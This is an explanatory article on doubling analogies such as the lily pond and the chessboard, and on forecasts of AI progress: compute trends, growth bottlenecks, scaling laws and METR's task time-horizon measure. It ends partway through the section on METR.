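# Doubling analogies and forecasts of sudden AI progress

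## The lily-pad argument and the arithmetic of doubling

The lily-pad argument is the claim that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) will look small for most of its course and then become overwhelming within a few doublings. It is named after a riddle about a pond, one of several stories (others involve rice on a chessboard and bacteria in a bottle) that show how repeated doubling produces larger numbers than people expect. People who expect AI to transform the world soon use the argument to explain why so few others expect it. Critics answer that nothing doubles forever, and some of them have predicted when AI progress would level off.

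### The riddle and its relatives

A water lily on a pond doubles in size every day. Left alone, it will cover the whole pond on day 30 and choke everything else in the water. The owner decides to cut it back once it covers half the pond. That happens on day 29, which leaves one day to act.

The coverage halves with each day counted back from the end of the month. The lily covers about 3% of the pond on day 25, about 0.1% on day 20 and about a millionth on day 10. On a one-hectare pond, the plant would fit under a saucer on day 10 and cover the floor of a small bedroom on day 20. A passer-by would see almost nothing for the first two thirds of the month, although the plant is growing at the same proportional rate as on the last day.

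The riddle appears in the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled how long population, industry, food production, pollution and resource use could keep growing. They learned it from Robert Lattès and used it to illustrate a feature of exponential growth, "the apparent suddenness with which it approaches a fixed limit". They were worried about delay, because an owner who waits until the problem is obvious has only one of his 30 days left.

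The same chapter retells a Persian legend. A courtier gives his king a chessboard and asks in return for one grain of rice for the first square and twice as many for each square as for the one before. The tenth square takes 512 grains, the twenty-first more than a million, and the king runs out of rice long before the sixty-fourth. Each square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares put together. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil applied this story to technology in a 2001 essay, which Business Insider's *Google's genius futurist uses this zany Asian folktale* reprints in part. In the reprinted part, the first half of the board is "fairly uneventful" and ends with about four billion grains, one large field's worth. The second half holds four billion times as much.

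In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), the physicist Albert Bartlett imagined bacteria that divide once a minute. One bacterium goes into a bottle at 11:00 a.m., and the bottle is full at noon. It is half full at 11:59, and at 11:55 it is only 3% full, with the rest "just yearning for development". Someone had written to a newspaper in Boulder, Colorado, that population growth in the valley was no problem because the valley had fifteen times as much open land as developed land. Bartlett pointed out that this put the valley at four minutes to noon. In his lecture *Arithmetic, Population and Energy*, he called people's failure to understand exponential growth the "greatest shortcoming of the human race".

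Kurzweil applied the lily-pad story to AI in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. A lake owner sees pads on less than 1% of his lake, decides he can safely take a holiday, and comes home to find the lake covered and the fish dead. Seven doublings, a factor of 128, were enough to cover it. The next paragraph turns to Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. Kurzweil attributes the defeat to computer power doubling every year.

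The argument was still in use in April 2026, when Stephen Toback published *The AI Bottle* on a Duke University site. He supposed that AI stands at Bartlett's five minutes to the hour, so that a world that looks 97% empty of superintelligence is a few doublings from saturation. He used a doubling time of 3.4 months, based on growth in the computing used to train the largest models. He credited that number to Epoch AI, but it is OpenAI's, from 2018. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a doubling time of five to six months for 2010 to 2024. The five doublings needed to go from 3% to full would take 17 months at Toback's rate and 25 to 30 months at the slower one.

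Other versions of the argument don't use data. *The ancient riddle of the lily pond has never felt more relevant*, a post by the consultancy Digital Leadership Associates, assigns AI's decades as a niche field to days 1 to 25 and the arrival of ChatGPT to days 26 to 29. Nobody has measured whatever the pond stands for, so these dates only express a feeling about AI.

### Exponential growth and its missing knee

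A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant factor in each equal period. Linear growth adds a constant amount instead, as when a miser puts ten dollars under the mattress every year. In symbols, exponential growth is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the amount at the start, t is the time since then and T is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. Mathematicians more often write the same curve as N₀ × e^(rt), with r as the continuous growth rate, and then T = ln 2 / r. Because ln 2 is about 0.69, a rule of thumb follows, which the Club of Rome study also gives: divide 70 by the percentage growth per year to get the doubling time in years. Money at 7% interest doubles in about ten years. (The rule is good only for slow growth. The lily grows 100% a day, and the rule would have it double in 0.7 days.)

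A doubling time is constant only if growth is exponential, and real quantities often grow faster or slower than that. World population was growing by about 0.3% a year in 1650, which implies a doubling time of nearly 250 years. By 1970 the rate was 2.1% and the doubling time was 33 years, so population grew faster than exponentially over those three centuries.

The easiest way to check whether growth is exponential is to plot the quantity on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances up the axis stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth makes a straight line. If the line bends upward, the doubling time is getting shorter, and if it bends downward, the doubling time is getting longer.

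On an ordinary scale the same curve seems to lie flat for a long time and then shoot up. Kurzweil calls the turn the "knee of the curve", marks it on a chart, and writes that information technology was beginning to reach it in 2005. A blog post from the same year, *singularity is near* (2005), objects that exponential curves do not have knees, and the objection is correct. Moving along an exponential is the same as multiplying it by a constant:

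N(t + s) = 2^(s/T) × N(t)

Every stretch of the curve is a scaled copy of every other stretch of the same length. On a plot of the lily's growth over 30 days, with 100% at the top, the curve seems to bend upward at around day 25. On a plot that stops at day 20, with 0.1% at the top, the bend seems to come at around day 15, when the lily covers 0.003% of the water. The bend always appears near the right-hand edge, so, in the words of *singularity is near*, "you'll always think the knee just occurred recently".

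The lily doubles on both day 19 and day 29, but on day 29 one more doubling will cover the pond, which is the threshold the owner cares about. The suddenness in the riddle comes from this threshold and from how late the owner starts paying attention. Kurzweil partly concedes this when he defines the knee of the curve as the stage at which the trend "becomes noticeable", since that depends on who is looking and what they are looking for.

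Growth can therefore be very fast without any discontinuity. The lily spreads from half the pond to all of it on the last day, exactly as the trend of the first 29 days predicts. A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend, as if the lily had gone from 3% of the pond on day 25 to all of it on day 26.

### A pond a thousand times larger

Suppose the pond is a thousand times larger than its owner thinks. The lily needs ten more days to fill it, because ten doublings multiply its size by 1,024.

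Bartlett makes the point with new bottles. At 11:58 some farsighted bacteria notice that space is running out, and after an expensive search they find three more empty bottles at 11:59. They now have four times the space they thought they had. All four bottles are full at 12:02. In general, moving the finish line k times farther away buys a delay of

T × log₂ k

and a logarithm grows very slowly.

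The best thing about the lily-pad argument is that it shows how a forecaster can badly misjudge what some level of AI requires and still be roughly right about the decade in which it arrives. Critics who only repeat that exponential growth can't continue forever tend to miss this. A forecaster who underestimates the requirements by a factor of a thousand is wrong by ten doubling times. O'Neill and colleagues report that the difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months, and at that pace ten doublings take less than six years.

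But the wait is proportional to T, so it doubles if the doubling time turns out to be twice as long. If the doubling time keeps lengthening, the lily may never cover the pond. The forecast is therefore much more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the distance left to cover.

### The same pond with a ceiling

Real lilies run short of light, nutrients and open water before they reach the far bank. The simplest description of growth under a limit is the logistic curve, also called an S-curve or sigmoid. Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, a chapter against Kurzweil, states the law behind it: the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth that remains. As an equation for the size X,

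dX/dt = a × X × (1 − X/M)

and its solution is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens, and a is the early growth rate. The inflection point, t₀, is when the curve stops speeding up and starts slowing down, which happens when X reaches half of M. Long before that, X is tiny compared with M, so the last factor in the first equation is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential.

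A lily that grows logistically matches the riddle's early growth if its maximum area M is the whole pond, its initial growth rate a is ln 2 (one doubling a day) and its inflection point falls on day 30. The share of the pond covered on day t is then 1 / (1 + 2^(30 − t)).

| Day | Doubling without a limit | Logistic lily |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.0977% | 0.0976% |
| 25 | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 27 | 12.5% | 11.1% |
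| 28 | 25% | 20% |
| 29 | 50% | 33% |
| 30 | 100% | 50% |
| 32 | (full) | 80% |
| 35 | (full) | 97% |

On day 20 the areas covered by the two lilies differ by one part in a thousand, which is too little to see. On day 30 the unlimited lily has filled the pond, while the logistic one has covered half of it and is about to slow down. The logistic lily doesn't pass 99% until day 37, and it never quite covers the whole pond.

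A ceiling on growth removes the sudden jump on the last day, but the change is still fast. The logistic lily goes from 3% to 97% of the pond in ten days, after 25 days in which hardly anything seemed to happen. Answering the lily-pad argument with "it will be an S-curve" leaves open whether the steep part lies ahead and how high the curve goes.

Modis assumes that nobody could confuse the two curves once the gap between them reaches 15%, and calculates that the logistic curve is then at about 13% of its ceiling. In the pond, the owner could tell which lily he has by day 27. Modis then argues that what Kurzweil sees as a knee must lie between 7% and 13% of an eventual ceiling, which would leave room for at most fourteenfold growth. His examples are American oil production, transistors per chip and world population. The calculation is sound, but the conclusion assumes that the ceiling is near.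 Modis picks each knee by judging when a trend began to matter to society, and mathematically that moment need not fall at any fixed share of the final level.

His own forecasts show how this can go wrong. Modis fitted S-curves to the number of internet users and concluded that the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population, and that the European Union would not rise much above 67%. More than 90% of people in both places are now online. Internet use does have a ceiling, since a country cannot have more users than people, but the fitted curves put it too low.

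The trouble is general. A logistic curve has three unknown constants, so, as *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out, three perfect measurements would pin it down completely, while a little noise leaves the turning point and the maximum very uncertain. The formula shows why. Early on, it reduces to

X(t) ≈ M × e^(−a × t₀) × e^(at)

Early measurements are enough to estimate the growth rate a and the product M × e^(−a × t₀), but not M and t₀ separately. A pond 1,024 times larger, with an inflection point ten days later, would produce almost the same early measurements. On day 20, the lily's size in the two ponds would differ by about a tenth of a percent, so any larger measurement error would hide the difference.

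Early data on the lily's growth reveal little about its ceiling, so anyone confident in either a plateau or a full pond needs other evidence, such as knowledge of what the lily feeds on. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) accepts that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, but adds that this need not happen at the moment someone analyses it. That warning applies directly to fitting curves to AI data.

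### What the analogy takes for granted

The riddle assumes answers to several open questions about AI. The lily-pad argument works for AI only if the growth rate stays constant, the plotted quantity is the one that matters, nothing slows growth before the endpoint, someone knows where the endpoint is, and observers fail to notice what is happening.

The 1972 book that popularised the lily also shows how a growth rate can change. It projected that the world's population would quadruple in sixty years, to more than 14 billion in the early 2030s, if mortality kept falling and fertility fell no faster than it had before. The arithmetic was correct, but birth rates fell much faster, and the population passed 8 billion only in 2022. An assumption of constant growth should therefore be rechecked every few years. For AI, the rate could also rise, if AI begins to speed up its own development.

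A less obvious difficulty is that the quantity plotted may not be the one that matters. In the pond they are the same, because the area covered by lilies both doubles and kills the fish. In Kurzweil's chess example they differ. Computer power doubled, but the match Kasparov lost depended on playing strength, and the passage gives no curve for that. O'Neill and colleagues extend their seven-month doubling to 2030 and arrive at AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4", the OpenAI model of 2023. Their projection measures the difficulty of the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, and they add that nobody yet knows whether the trend holds for real-world tasks. Five thousand times is about twelve doublings. If each doubling makes an AI more useful by the same amount, its usefulness grows in twelve equal steps, with no explosion at the end. If an AI is worth little until it can do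 a whole job unaided and a great deal afterwards, the change will feel even more abrupt than in the pond. The doubling time is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which one to expect.

Growth can also meet a bottleneck, an input or step that grows more slowly than the rest and so limits the whole. Toback names two candidates, electricity and the stock of human-written text, but his analogy has trouble with them because a full bottle stands for both AI having displaced human work and AI having run out of resources. Lilies cover the pond and run out of room at the same moment, but AI might not reach its two limits together. It might run out of resources before it transforms the economy, so that progress stalls when it has displaced little human work. Or its resources might support growth far beyond that level, in which case AI would transform the economy without slowing down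 and keep improving.

The thousandfold pond shows that a rough estimate of the threshold is enough, but only if the threshold is a level of the quantity that is doubling. If a certain amount of computing is enough for human-level AI, a forecast that misjudges that amount will be off by a few doublings. But if human-level AI also needs something that extra computing does not supply, counting doublings cannot give a date.

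The surprise in the lily-pad story also depends on the owner's inattention. The Foundation for American Innovation's *empiricists vs extrapolators* (February 2026) uses the term "exponential blindness" for people's habit of underestimating the pace of AI, and O'Neill and colleagues likewise hold that people expect change to follow a straight line. Psychologists have run experiments on how well people answer riddles of this kind. This blindness makes the outcome surprising but does not change how fast the lily grows. Kurzweil writes that the explosion is unexpected only for those who do not follow the trajectory. An owner who knows the area of his pond and measures the lily on days 10 and 12 can calculate that it will cover the pond on day 30, provided that it keeps doubling, and he then has eighteen days to cut it back.

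## Computing power from the Lake Michigan comparison to today's data centers

Computing power is the obvious first test of the lily-pad argument because it has doubled dozens of times and engineers kept records. In a May 2013 article for the American magazine Mother Jones, the journalist Kevin Drum compared those doublings to filling Lake Michigan. *Kevin Drum's Article about AI and Technology*, a forum post, quotes the comparison at length. In Drum's story, someone pours one fluid ounce of water into the empty lake in 1940, two ounces eighteen months later, four ounces eighteen months after that, and so on. By 1970 the lake holds a swimming pool's worth of water. In 2010 the water is still only inches deep, but it is about 40 feet deep by 2020, and the lake is full by 2025.

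Drum took the idea from Kurzweil's chessboard, as he explained in a companion post, Mother Jones' *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?* (2013). He was responding to the complaint that the AI examples of 2013 (driverless cars, IBM's quiz program Watson) were underwhelming. Drum replied that one should expect underwhelming examples shortly before the end of the doublings. Computers had gone from a trillionth of the brain's power to a thousandth. The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013) quotes his line that a thousandth was still "not much more than the computing power of a hamster".

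One should also expect weak examples a long way from the end, so Drum's reply works only if he knew how big the lake was.

### The size of the lake

Lake Michigan holds about 1,180 cubic miles of water, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ fluid ounces. Starting from one fluid ounce, filling it takes about 57 doublings. At eighteen months each, these take 85.5 years, from 1940 to the middle of 2025. The analogy's intermediate levels are also right. In 2010 the lake would be less than a tenth of a percent full, which is about three inches of water given its average depth of 279 feet.

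According to ConservativeHome, Drum started in 1940 because he dated the first programmable computer to that year, and he chose Lake Michigan because its volume in fluid ounces supposedly equals the brain's processing power in calculations per second. But Drum put the brain at 10 petaflops, or 10¹⁶ calculations per second, according to Wood (2013) in *Your Brain = Lake Michigan*, and the lake holds about 17 times that many fluid ounces. A computer that started at one calculation per second would need only 53 doublings to match the brain, around 2020.

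As with the thousandfold pond, an error of that size hardly matters. Drum's 2018 update in Mother Jones, *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon*, used 30 petaflops, which moves the date by less than two and a half years.

The brain is the only machine known to produce human intelligence, so its processing rate is a reasonable guess at how much hardware would be enough. Kurzweil estimated that rate in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the essay behind most forecasts of this kind. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Nobody knows how many arithmetic operations one signal between neurons corresponds to, so the true figure could be very different. Kurzweil argued that even a large error would shift his dates by only a few years.

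### What came true

Drum expected an average computer to match the brain by 2025, but a laptop from that year does between a few trillion and a few tens of trillions of operations per second, depending on the precision required. It falls short of 10 petaflops by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

Data centers passed Drum's estimate of the human brain's computing power long ago. One H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit for counting AI hardware, does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so ten of them match his estimate. The largest known data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, it has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, which is 150,000 times Drum's estimate.

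Both of Kurzweil's dates were too early. He expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's computing power by 2010, but they took about three years longer. He expected $1,000 to buy the same power around 2023, but $1,000 at that time bought a graphics card about 200 times too slow. At the current rate of improvement in AI chips, the seven or eight doublings needed to close that gap would take until the mid-2030s.

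Kurzweil's claim that the doubling time for computing per dollar would keep shrinking has failed. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that computing per dollar doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by 2001. He concluded that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially. He foresaw that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was an S-curve and would end by 2019, but he thought a new technology such as three-dimensional circuits would keep the acceleration going. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, which is slower than the rate Kurzweil found for 2001.

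Forecasts for AI also depended on software. In 2013 Drum expected computers as smart as people by 2040. *Will a Robot Take your Job?* (Diana, 2017) reports that a later article of his moved full human-level AI to 2045. In 2018 Drum called software "almost certainly the gating item". Quartz's 2013 reply to him, *Robots will take our jobs, but it’s hard to say when*, had made the same point. Computers had long had the power of a honeybee's brain, but nobody could build a tiny robot that lived like a honeybee. Drum had spent at least ten paragraphs on Moore's law and only one sentence on the software problem.

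The objection was fair, but software turned out to depend on hardware more than it implied. Training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data worked, and nobody could do that until the computing was affordable. By Drum's figure, a brain performs about 10²⁵ operations in its first thirty years. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay on the future of AI training, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2022. The two numbers may be close by coincidence, but what happened looks more like thirty years of brain activity compressed into one training run than a brain's worth of computing power in every laptop.

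After 2025 had passed, Kotak announced in *Prashant Kotak's Shortform* that Lake Michigan was full and that machine intelligence would exceed humanity's tenfold within six years. Four more doublings would fill sixteen lakes. But Kotak inferred from the date that the lake was full, and he moved from computing power to intelligence without measuring either.

### Nine more years at 3.4 months

For AI, the more relevant quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated it for the largest training runs since 2012. Where a paper described its network in enough detail, the researchers counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, assuming the chips ran at about a third of their rated speed. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, the two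 methods agreed to within 10%.

From AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from late 2017, training compute grew 300,000-fold. It doubled every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years for systems from 1959 to 2012. Better chips explained some of this growth, but most of it came because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years but warned that cost would eventually limit it. Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) focused mainly on cost. Nine more years of growth would multiply training compute by about 3.6 billion if it doubled every 3.4 months, or by about 260,000 if it doubled every six months. A less than twofold difference in doubling time therefore changes the result by a factor of nearly 14,000.

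A rough cost estimate shows which growth rate was possible. In 2018, the largest training runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars. Suppose the hardware cost $5 million and chips gave 49% more performance per dollar every year, as they have since 2023. After nine years, doubling computing power every six months would require about $36 billion of hardware, roughly the cost of a very large data center now. Doubling it every 3.4 months would require about $500 trillion, several times the world's annual output.

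The fast trend broke almost at once. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had. With more models and later data, the doubling time for 2012 to 2022 comes out at 5.7 months. The largest training run known by mid-2026 was that of xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. That is some 3,400 times AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every six months would have given about 45,000 times, and doubling every 3.4 months about 170 million. (AlphaGo Zero was far above the usual size for its time, so a comparison that starts from it makes later growth look slow.)

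So anyone who still extrapolates with a 3.4-month doubling time, as Toback did in 2026, is using a rate that ended eight years ago.

Even when it was current, the number wasn't clear evidence that advanced AI would come soon. Garfinkel pointed out in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that it could just as easily support the opposite view. If the progress of those years had taken 300,000 times more compute, then additional compute was producing less progress than people had thought, and progress would slow when money for more compute ran short. Compute growth did slow after 2018, but progress didn't obviously slow with it, partly because companies also learned to get more from each operation.

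### Where the growth comes from now

These are the current rates. The rates for compute, spending and chips come from Epoch AI, and the rate for algorithmic efficiency comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run models on benchmarks.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
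| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3× | 7.6 months |
| Computing power of new AI chips, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

The rate for training compute has a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. There is little evidence for the last two years because the leading companies have stopped publishing the size of their training runs.

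The growth in cost (3.5×) multiplied by the growth in performance per dollar (1.49×) is 5.2×, almost exactly the growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth comes from extra spending, as companies buy more chips. Drum and Kurzweil based their forecasts on chips getting cheaper, which accounts for the remaining quarter. If spending on training stopped growing, compute would double every 1.7 years, close to Drum's eighteen months.

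Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a model of a given ability needs than a year earlier. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold each year. To isolate the contribution of better algorithms, the study looks only at models that anyone can download, so that competition between sellers doesn't distort prices. Removing the effect of cheaper hardware then leaves an improvement of about 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two other estimates and finds that all three imply compute requirements halving every six to eight months.

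That agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold, and that much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a different method and estimates 16× to 60×. If efficiency grows by the more modest 3× a year, compute and efficiency together grow 15× a year and double about every three months. Toback's doubling time is therefore roughly right for the two combined, though that isn't what he was describing.

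### Money, electricity, chips and text

Most of the growth comes from increased spending, so spending is the first place to look for a limit. In 2018 OpenAI wrote that absolute limits were far off, because the world spent $1 trillion a year on all computer hardware. Investment in AI chips and data centers alone is now approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings or borrow.

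The leading AI companies can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic already had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies start with a fifth of the total and grow a third faster than the whole, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can't grow much faster than the industry. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its investment every year. Even doubling would raise annual investment from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, about a fifteenth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that growth at this pace is possible only if AI first makes the economy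 grow much faster.

Electricity gives a similar result. OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If capacity kept tripling each year until 2030, one company would draw about as much power as the entire United States uses now. That won't happen, and OpenAI's own forecast of low double-digit gigawatts for 2027 already implies slower growth. Worldwide, AI draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and connecting one to the grid can take longer, since it may need new power lines and power plants. Developers can avoid this wait by generating power on site with gas turbines or by spreading a training run over several sites, though both options make training more expensive or more complicated.

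Chip supply is growing fast, but more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5× a year since. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Each chip also needs several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies can make, so more processors don't help without more memory. The hourly rent for an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, and an analysis from May, listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

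The world has far more chips than a single training run needs. Twenty million H100 equivalents, roughly the number sold by the end of 2025, could perform about 2 × 10²⁹ operations in a year at a third of their rated speed. Training Grok 4 took about a quarter of a percent of that. The constraint is that a company must divide its chips among training new models, running experiments and serving customers.

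Time also limits growth in computing power. Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, but a run longer than nine months is usually a mistake, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods will finish with a better model. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach nine months around 2027. If runs stop lengthening, training compute will grow by about 3.6× a year instead of 5×, unless companies add chips faster. Larger projects also take longer to prepare. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year of lead time, which would delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

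The stock of human-written text is the one input that hardly grows. When developers have more compute, they usually enlarge the model and its training data in equal proportion, so the text they need grows with the square root of compute. With compute growing 5× a year, they need about 2.2× as much text each year. At that rate, a stock ten times larger than what today's models use would last less than three years, and training on all of it four times would add less than two more.

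Developers have two main responses to the limited supply of data. A model can write its own training material, called synthetic data. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a checker marks the answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Both methods use compute, which is still growing, to produce more data. The evidence so far favours them. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning, in September 2024. Since then the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, has risen 14 points a year, against 6 for models without such training. *Slowdown After 2028* questions whether reinforcement learning can sustain this pace, and many kinds of work have no automatic checker.

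Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends in investment, data, hardware and energy can all continue until 2030. The most credible threats it identifies are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or power. In 2024, Epoch estimated that the largest feasible training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-4's. Reaching that figure from Grok 4 in five years requires growth of about 3.3× a year, so even under this optimistic estimate, the doubling time would lengthen from five months to seven.

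The disagreement about what comes afterwards is smaller than it first appears. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly once spending levels off, so that progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. With flat spending, the doubling time would indeed be about four times as long, at 1.7 years instead of 5.2 months. Epoch AI accepts that compute can't keep growing at the present rate without an economic transformation, but sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. Companies would still add chips every year, the chips would still improve, and researchers could train new models with the compute they had. Growth would continue, but so much more slowly that an extrapolation from the present rate would be badly wrong within a few years.

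### Exponential inputs and slower results

A lily that doubles covers twice as much water. A company that doubles its compute does not get a model that is twice as good. Developers measure a model's error by how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and over a wide range this error L follows a power law in the training compute C:

L = A × C^(−0.05)

Here A is a constant, and 0.05 is close to the value researchers found in early measurements on language models. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by another 11%. Halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. At 5.2 months per doubling, those 20 doublings take nearly nine years.

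Compute growth of 5× a year therefore lowers the error by about 8% a year, or about 13% if efficiency gains count as extra compute. With flat spending and no efficiency gains, the error would fall by 2% a year. These figures are slightly too high, because text is partly unpredictable and no amount of compute can bring the error to zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index has likewise risen in a straight line while compute multiplied.

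The results are still substantial, because a steady fall in error can have an accelerating effect on what a model can do. Each time the rate of fatal mistakes per step halves, the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing doubles. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and at 0.5% it has an even chance of completing 138.

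But if the mistake rate fell only as fast as the prediction error, that doubling would take nearly nine years, or about five with the efficiency gains, while O'Neill and colleagues report seven months. Models become reliable much faster than they get better at predicting text, and the scaling law doesn't explain why. To learn how long a task an AI can finish, researchers have to give it tasks and time people doing the same work.

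## METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, times professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives AI models the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) summarized each model's results as one number, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a task takes human professionals when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR's chart of these horizons is the best-known evidence that AI's abilities, and not just the computing power behind them, grow exponentially.

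### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If three people succeeded in 60, 90 and 150 minutes, the task's human time would be the cube root of 60 × 90 × 150, or 93 minutes. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

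Each AI then gets six attempts at every task. A program called a scaffold lets it use tools, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The AI's working time doesn't count toward its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AIs are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI works for two hours.

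Next, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here t is the number of minutes a human takes to complete a task, and p is the model's chance of completing it. The constant α is higher for more able models, and β describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so nine tasks from one family count as three. The curve is logistic, like the one for the lily, but it describes a single model's chances on short and long tasks, so it implies no ceiling on progress.

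At a success rate of 50% the left side of the equation is zero, which gives the time horizon:

t = 2^(α/β)

An imaginary model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2⁷ minutes, or a little over two hours. It completes 86% of 16-minute tasks and 24% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is only 26 minutes, and its 99% horizon is 38 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would make the result unreliable.

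Finally, METR plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the number of doublings per year. The earlier steps don't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length might have an even chance on each task, or it might always complete half of them and never the other half. METR finds a mixture of the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models and tasks, the attempts at a given task all had the same result 83% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this would happen only about 60% of the time if every attempt were independent. Repeating a task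 therefore adds little information, and METR can get a more precise horizon only by building more tasks.

Long tasks are hard to create because they can't just be collections of short ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system in which every repair exposes a new fault.

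### The published doubling times

METR based its first estimate on models released between 2019 and early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about 50 minutes. That is ten and a half doublings in six years, or about one every seven months.

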